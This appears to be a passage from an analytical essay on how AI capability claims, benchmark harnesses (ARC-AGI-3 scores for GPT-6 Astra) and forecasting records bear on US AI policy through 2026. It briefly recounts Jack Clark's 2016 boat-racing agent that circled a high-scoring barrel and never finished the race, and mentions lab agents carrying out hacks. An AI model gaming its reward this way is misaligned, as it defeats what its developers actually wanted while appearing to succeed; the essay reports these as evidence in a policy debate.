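A test with sound questions can still produce very different scores depending on the harness, the software that passes the model each question and determines what it can remember. The Apple puzzles had shown how much a limit on the length of answers could matter. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra provided a starker example of how the test setup can affect scores.

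The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and goal of each game, and scores higher by using fewer actions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, published results for two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The rows below show how much reasoning the testers allowed the model.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
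|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record of a long game instead of losing the early part. The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did, since Astra scored far higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness.

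OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its complaint.

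OpenAI's best model has scores of both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on games that people can solve, so skeptics and enthusiasts could each truthfully cite the score that suits them. Enthusiasts could add that, with the Provider Adapter, the model used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the higher score and said that Astra had reached the test's ceiling.

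The most misleading comparison used scores from both harnesses. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol had used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a large improvement. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the same comparison.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it runs every company's model the same way. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers get, because OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. When a report gives only one score, readers need to know which harness produced it.

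ARC Prize also recorded a mistake of its own. Before the launch, it had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even when they solved a game, and Astra's results disproved this within months. But ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a model could learn any skill as efficiently as a person can, and it repeated this when Astra came close to a perfect score. Because it set that limit in advance, it can't fairly be accused of changing its standard after seeing the result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much ordinary work.

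### Scores, reliability and money

Pessimists have a much better record on reliability than on benchmark scores. In Steinhardt's first contest, only one of the four results fell below the forecast, and it was for pictures altered to fool the system. That is a single result about vision, but the biology trial supports the same conclusion. Its participants used models that did very well on written tests but still gave them instructions to order the wrong materials.

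The economic record is harder to interpret. In the survey about 2025, the median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, so even these forecasters, who expected rapid progress, underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

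They overestimated how much the public would care. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

Revenue is weak evidence of usefulness because it measures only what customers pay. Skeptics can argue that customers pay because of hype. That explanation is most plausible for first purchases and for buyers who, like Idaho's officials, can't judge the system they are using.

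## Which error does more harm in policy?

Bowman thought underclaiming would harm policy in two ways. People would stop believing researchers' accurate warnings, and society would prepare too late for better systems. Events since 2024 give the first claim weak support and the second somewhat more. But the US officials who resisted regulation in 2026 mostly argued that AI was too important to lose to China, a view they are very unlikely to have taken from papers that underrate language models.

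### Who loses credibility

An experiment could test the first claim. Researchers would recruit managers who use a model that works for them, and tell some of them that such models can't do the job. Every manager would then read the same accurate warning about bias, and the researchers would record who asked for an audit of the model. If the managers who heard the false statement were less likely to ask than the others, Bowman would be right about that audience. To find out which error reduces trust more, the researchers would also need a group that first heard an exaggerated claim about the model.

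Bowman cited no such test, but he mentioned that people sometimes trust a machine's decision more than a person's in the same situation, which is closer to what the skeptics fear.

Officials' public statements are weaker evidence, because a politician may give whichever reason sounds best. Still, when US officials dismissed warnings about AI, they usually attacked the motives of those who gave them. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, blamed public dislike of AI on a billion-dollar plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

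In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Sacks told them to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic, because a damaging cyberattack by their products could expose them to huge liability. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance found it odd that companies were begging for regulation and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

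Sacks and Vance were dismissing people who said AI was dangerously capable. The mechanism Bowman describes may well be real, but in these cases the people who lost credibility were suspected of exaggerating or serving their own interests. The developer Simon Willison reacts similarly to company forecasts. In a post about a *Politico* interview with Jack Clark of Anthropic, he wrote that he tends to ignore such hype from laboratories that are raising money and trying to influence US policy. He makes an exception for Clark, whose newsletter he has long admired, which fits Bowman's view that people listen to those with a good record.

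### Newton and Marcus

The journalist Casey Newton is a better example of someone who lost patience with skeptics because he thought they underrated AI. He published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer on December 5, 2024, just after attending the Curve, a new conference in Berkeley for engineers, safety researchers and people from government. He sorted critics into two camps, one that believes AI "is fake and sucks" and another that believes it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second and associated the first with Gary Marcus.

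Newton's best point was that critics focused on what AI does worst while developers were improving what it does best. Marcus had once published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed, and GPT-4 later answered them all correctly. Newton thought that people who kept predicting a crash were missing harms that were growing as the models improved. He quoted Amazon's security chief, who said that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. That count does not show how many of the attacks used AI, but Newton's advice does not depend on it. He wanted everyone to spend some time planning for a world in which larger models keep getting better.

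Marcus replied the next day, according to Mind Matters, and agreed about the planning. In the reply, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he said he would bet a lot that language models were running into diminishing returns, but not "the entire species". He argued that even a 5 percent chance he was wrong would be reason to start preparing immediately, because a global treaty might take ten years to negotiate.

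His best point was that AI can be dangerous without being clever. Someone can write propaganda with a model that can't tell true claims from false ones, and a model that makes things up could do terrible damage if an army used it to choose targets. Newton had therefore offered a false choice, since a model can be both overrated and dangerous.

Marcus also thought developers had probably trained newer models on the examples he had published, so GPT-4's success did not show that it had overcome the general weakness. Fresh examples of the same kind would test this, but neither man reported trying any.

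Marcus complained most strongly that Newton had misrepresented him. Newton had linked him to the view that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever", and that language models will fade as NFTs did. Marcus said he had told Newton by e-mail the day before that AI about as capable as a person across most mental work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) would come, though it would take new ideas. He also expected language models to survive as one tool among several.

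The complaint is largely fair. In his essay, Newton quotes Marcus as saying that AI will definitely improve, and concedes that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake. Newton mainly blames Marcus for giving other people's dismissals "academic credentials".

Others objected to the two camps. Benjamin Riley counted at least nine kinds of skeptic in a response that Willison (2024) linked to in *11th December 2024*. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, thought that AI was real but the hype was manufactured. Disconnect complained in *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* that people often leave skeptics out of the conversation until a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore.

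Newton reacted much as Bowman predicted an operator would, but he was impatient with Marcus, who hadn't denied that the systems worked. A skeptic who makes accurate claims may therefore still be judged by the cruder claims of other skeptics. Newton's impatience also did Marcus less harm than Bowman's argument would suggest, since Newton still agreed with him that AI needs its own regulator.

### Does disbelief delay preparation?

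Bowman's second claim is that underclaiming encourages complacency about powerful AI. He quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. To test the claim, one would need to know what officials believed about AI at a given time, where they got that belief, and what they did. The claim would be stronger if agencies that underestimated the models prepared later than others, and if their officials had relied on researchers who played the models down.

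The US government provided part of such a test. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results. In the spring of 2026, his administration began to reconsider. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to attack software that the government considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120.

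In June Trump issued an executive order on AI security and, four days later, a national security memorandum. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes both as more cautious than Trump's earlier policy, although their stated aims also include speeding up AI adoption.

The administration became more careful once officials had seen what a model could do. This supports Bowman's assumption that people prepare for abilities they believe models have, but it doesn't show that researchers had caused the earlier neglect. Trump's order of January 2025 was titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which suggests that he cut the testing rules to help American companies, whatever he thought of their models. A demonstration in a field where the threat was immediate changed officials' minds, and more accurate citations in NLP papers would probably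 not have had the same effect.

Exaggeration can also lead governments to act in time but do the wrong thing. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AGI was only a few years away, and a writer for Lawfare warned in response that governments could use such a short deadline to justify nearly anything. They might nationalize laboratories, shut out foreign researchers or ban some large models, and so stifle the work that could make AI safe.

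### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter a great deal but to change society slowly. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they call both normal and transformative. They mean the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI. They reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as something like a separate species.

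They forecast that the effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions will be enough to keep people in control, according to a course page at Aalborg University. That forecast could hold even if models improve. If a company released a model tomorrow that read scans better than any doctor, hospitals would still have to test it, buy it, train staff to use it and settle who is responsible for its mistakes.

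Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology* by oliviahelens, a blogger who disagrees with them. They also want officials to deal with catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. For example, a hospital with good backups is better off after a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures to control a superintelligence because these would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

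Marcus's 5 percent argument justifies some precautions but not others. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if AI proves dangerous. It is worth buying if the chance of danger is above 1 percent, so a 5 percent chance is enough. Now suppose a drastic measure would prevent the same damage but do $10 billion of harm if AI proves normal. It is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above about 9 percent (10/110), so at 5 percent the government should not adopt it.

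The figures are invented. If the danger is human extinction, even a probability close to zero would justify any measure that would work, so someone who takes that danger seriously can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning and still reject their advice.

The blogger raises a different objection. She grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but she thinks it more important to ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. They could accept much of her point and keep their forecast, because slow change can also be profound, as it was with electricity.

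Their position does not excuse officials who ignore harms that already exist. A review on Jotwell, a site where lawyers recommend new scholarship, notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws about deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

### Jack Clark's creature

In October 2025 Clark returned to the Curve and gave nearly the opposite warning. He co-founded Anthropic (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic co-founder warns that you should be afraid of AI*), so he has a large stake in people believing that AI is powerful. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light to find a pile of clothes. With AI, he said, we have turned on the light and found "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

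He accused unnamed people of spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is only a tool. He said that anyone who believes the creature isn't real is guaranteed to lose. This is a much stronger version of Bowman's worry about preparation.

Clark's main evidence was a decade of watching models improve as developers gave them more computing power. He also described an AI system that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had trained in 2016 to score points in a boat-racing video game. It steered its boat back to the same high-scoring barrel over and over, crashing into walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Developers can get a high score without getting what they wanted, and he thought the same problem remained in language models.

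The boat is good evidence of that problem but poor evidence that models are creatures, since quite simple software can go wrong in this way. Bender would object to the word "creature". Clark answered part of this objection when he published the speech, explaining that his argument didn't depend on whether models are self-aware and that he was afraid because models behave in ways nobody can fully explain or predict.

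The policies he proposed were milder than his language. He urged the public to force companies like his to share data on AI's economic effects, monitor their products for harm to children and to users' mental health, and publish details about models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. These rules would apply to Anthropic, so he wasn't simply asking for favors, although a large company can usually afford paperwork better than a small rival can. The rules would also serve Narayanan and Kapoor's aim of reducing uncertainty, because data about jobs is useful whether AI is a creature or a tool.

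### Why officials held back

Officials have used failed predictions to discredit warnings. On August 9, 2025, David Sacks declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) identifies him as a White House adviser and technology investor. In his post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that the doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the rest behind. Instead, five American companies kept overtaking one another.

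Sacks mostly did not underclaim. He praised strong improvements in quality and price, and he admitted that the situation could change. His most dismissive remarks were that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and that predictions of mass job losses were overhyped. He could reasonably say that no company had pulled far ahead by August 2025, but this didn't show that none ever would, and predictions of a rapid take-off at a later date had not yet been tested.

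He also did not say in the post that governments should therefore avoid regulation. He welcomed competition partly because he feared that companies and the state might work together to censor people. Still, a reader could easily take the failed prediction as a reason to relax. A forecast that was too high would then have caused the complacency that Bowman feared from underclaiming.

Officials also cited competition with China, and by 2026 this was their main argument. Trump used it against state laws in 2025, when he said that 50 different sets of rules would let China catch up, according to Quartz. In January 2026 Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the race, Fortune (2026) reported. In July Trump called AI "bigger than the internet ever was" and said he was considering controls but did not want to "come in second to China" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking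 at AI Controls*).

By September, the AI laboratories' own agents had carried out a series of hacks. Trump still rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that America would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate, according to WYSO. Vance said he wanted smart regulation but also warned of an arms race with China.

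Underclaiming does not explain some political statements about AI, because they don't depend on AI being weak. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin describes a story popular in Washington in which the first country to reach AGI will use it to build still better AI. An official who thought language models could do very little would have no reason to fear China's models. At the end of September, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

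Trump did play down the danger, calling fears of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". Corky (2026) quoted the remark on a discussion site, in *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*. This comes closer to the complacency Bowman had in mind, but Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and a conspiracy, and did not cite anything models had failed to do. He may also have had economic reasons, since AP notes that spending on AI had produced a large share of the growth in his second term.

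What people expect of AI is therefore a poor guide to the rules they want:

| | What they expect | What they want governments to do |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Language models will stall, and AGI will come later by other methods | Regulate now and start work on a global treaty |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large effects, spread over decades | Build resilience and avoid drastic measures |
| Clark | Very powerful systems, perhaps soon | Make companies publish much more |
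| Trump in 2026 | Whoever wins AI, wins | Avoid rules that might slow American companies |

Marcus expects the least from language models but wants the strongest rules. Trump has some of the highest expectations of AI and is the most reluctant to restrict it. Persuading an official who shares Trump's priorities that models are better than he thought may only make him more eager to win the AI race.

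### Companies and the rules

Skeptics say hype does harm by creating this eagerness. They have evidence that officials adopt systems too quickly, including the faulty voice test that led to students losing their visas, though few of their cases involve language models. They also say that grand predictions lead governments to serve the companies making those predictions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to ignore the effects AI is already having. In its view, the US government has become the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump.

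In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus blames the scenario *AI 2027*, whose talking points he heard repeated in Washington. He calls such writing practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is close. He may be right about who benefits, but similar talking points don't show where officials got their ideas. Officials could also fear China's progress even if no company exaggerated its own.

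Companies' influence on policy is easier to document than the effect of their hype. On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an order on AI in front of technology executives, but he canceled the signing hours beforehand. He said that he disliked parts of the text and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead, Fortune (2026) reported. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned Trump to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models.

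Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, who have strong views on AI or large investments in it, helped stop an order that would have affected the industry. Sacks expects great benefits from AI and thinks regulation would delay them, but the reports don't show that anyone misled Trump about what models can do. Musk and Zuckerberg could probably have reached him whatever they said about AI. Trump still issued his order on AI security 12 days after the calls.

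The companies also got a voluntary accord, which the leaders of six of them signed with Trump on September 29. It commits those six to internal controls and outside audits. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Arnold & Porter think such promises may gradually affect what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

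According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to set up their control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want the independent committee overseeing those teams to meet by January 31, 2027. Until the auditors report, nobody can say whether they will check the companies' claims properly.

Officials were also trying to head off stricter laws. In November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the government would soon list the rules that already applied to AI laboratories. He hoped this would give the public confidence in the companies. Otherwise, he warned, Congress might write a law that "could kill the industry" (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

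Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes Congress more likely to try to regulate AI. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). We can't tell from the poll whether warnings about powerful AI had persuaded them, because its question combined AI and data centers. Before the election, AP had reported that many voters opposed new data centers and worried about jobs and their children's education. Someone who doesn't want a data center near her home may vote for stricter rules whatever she thinks chatbots can do.
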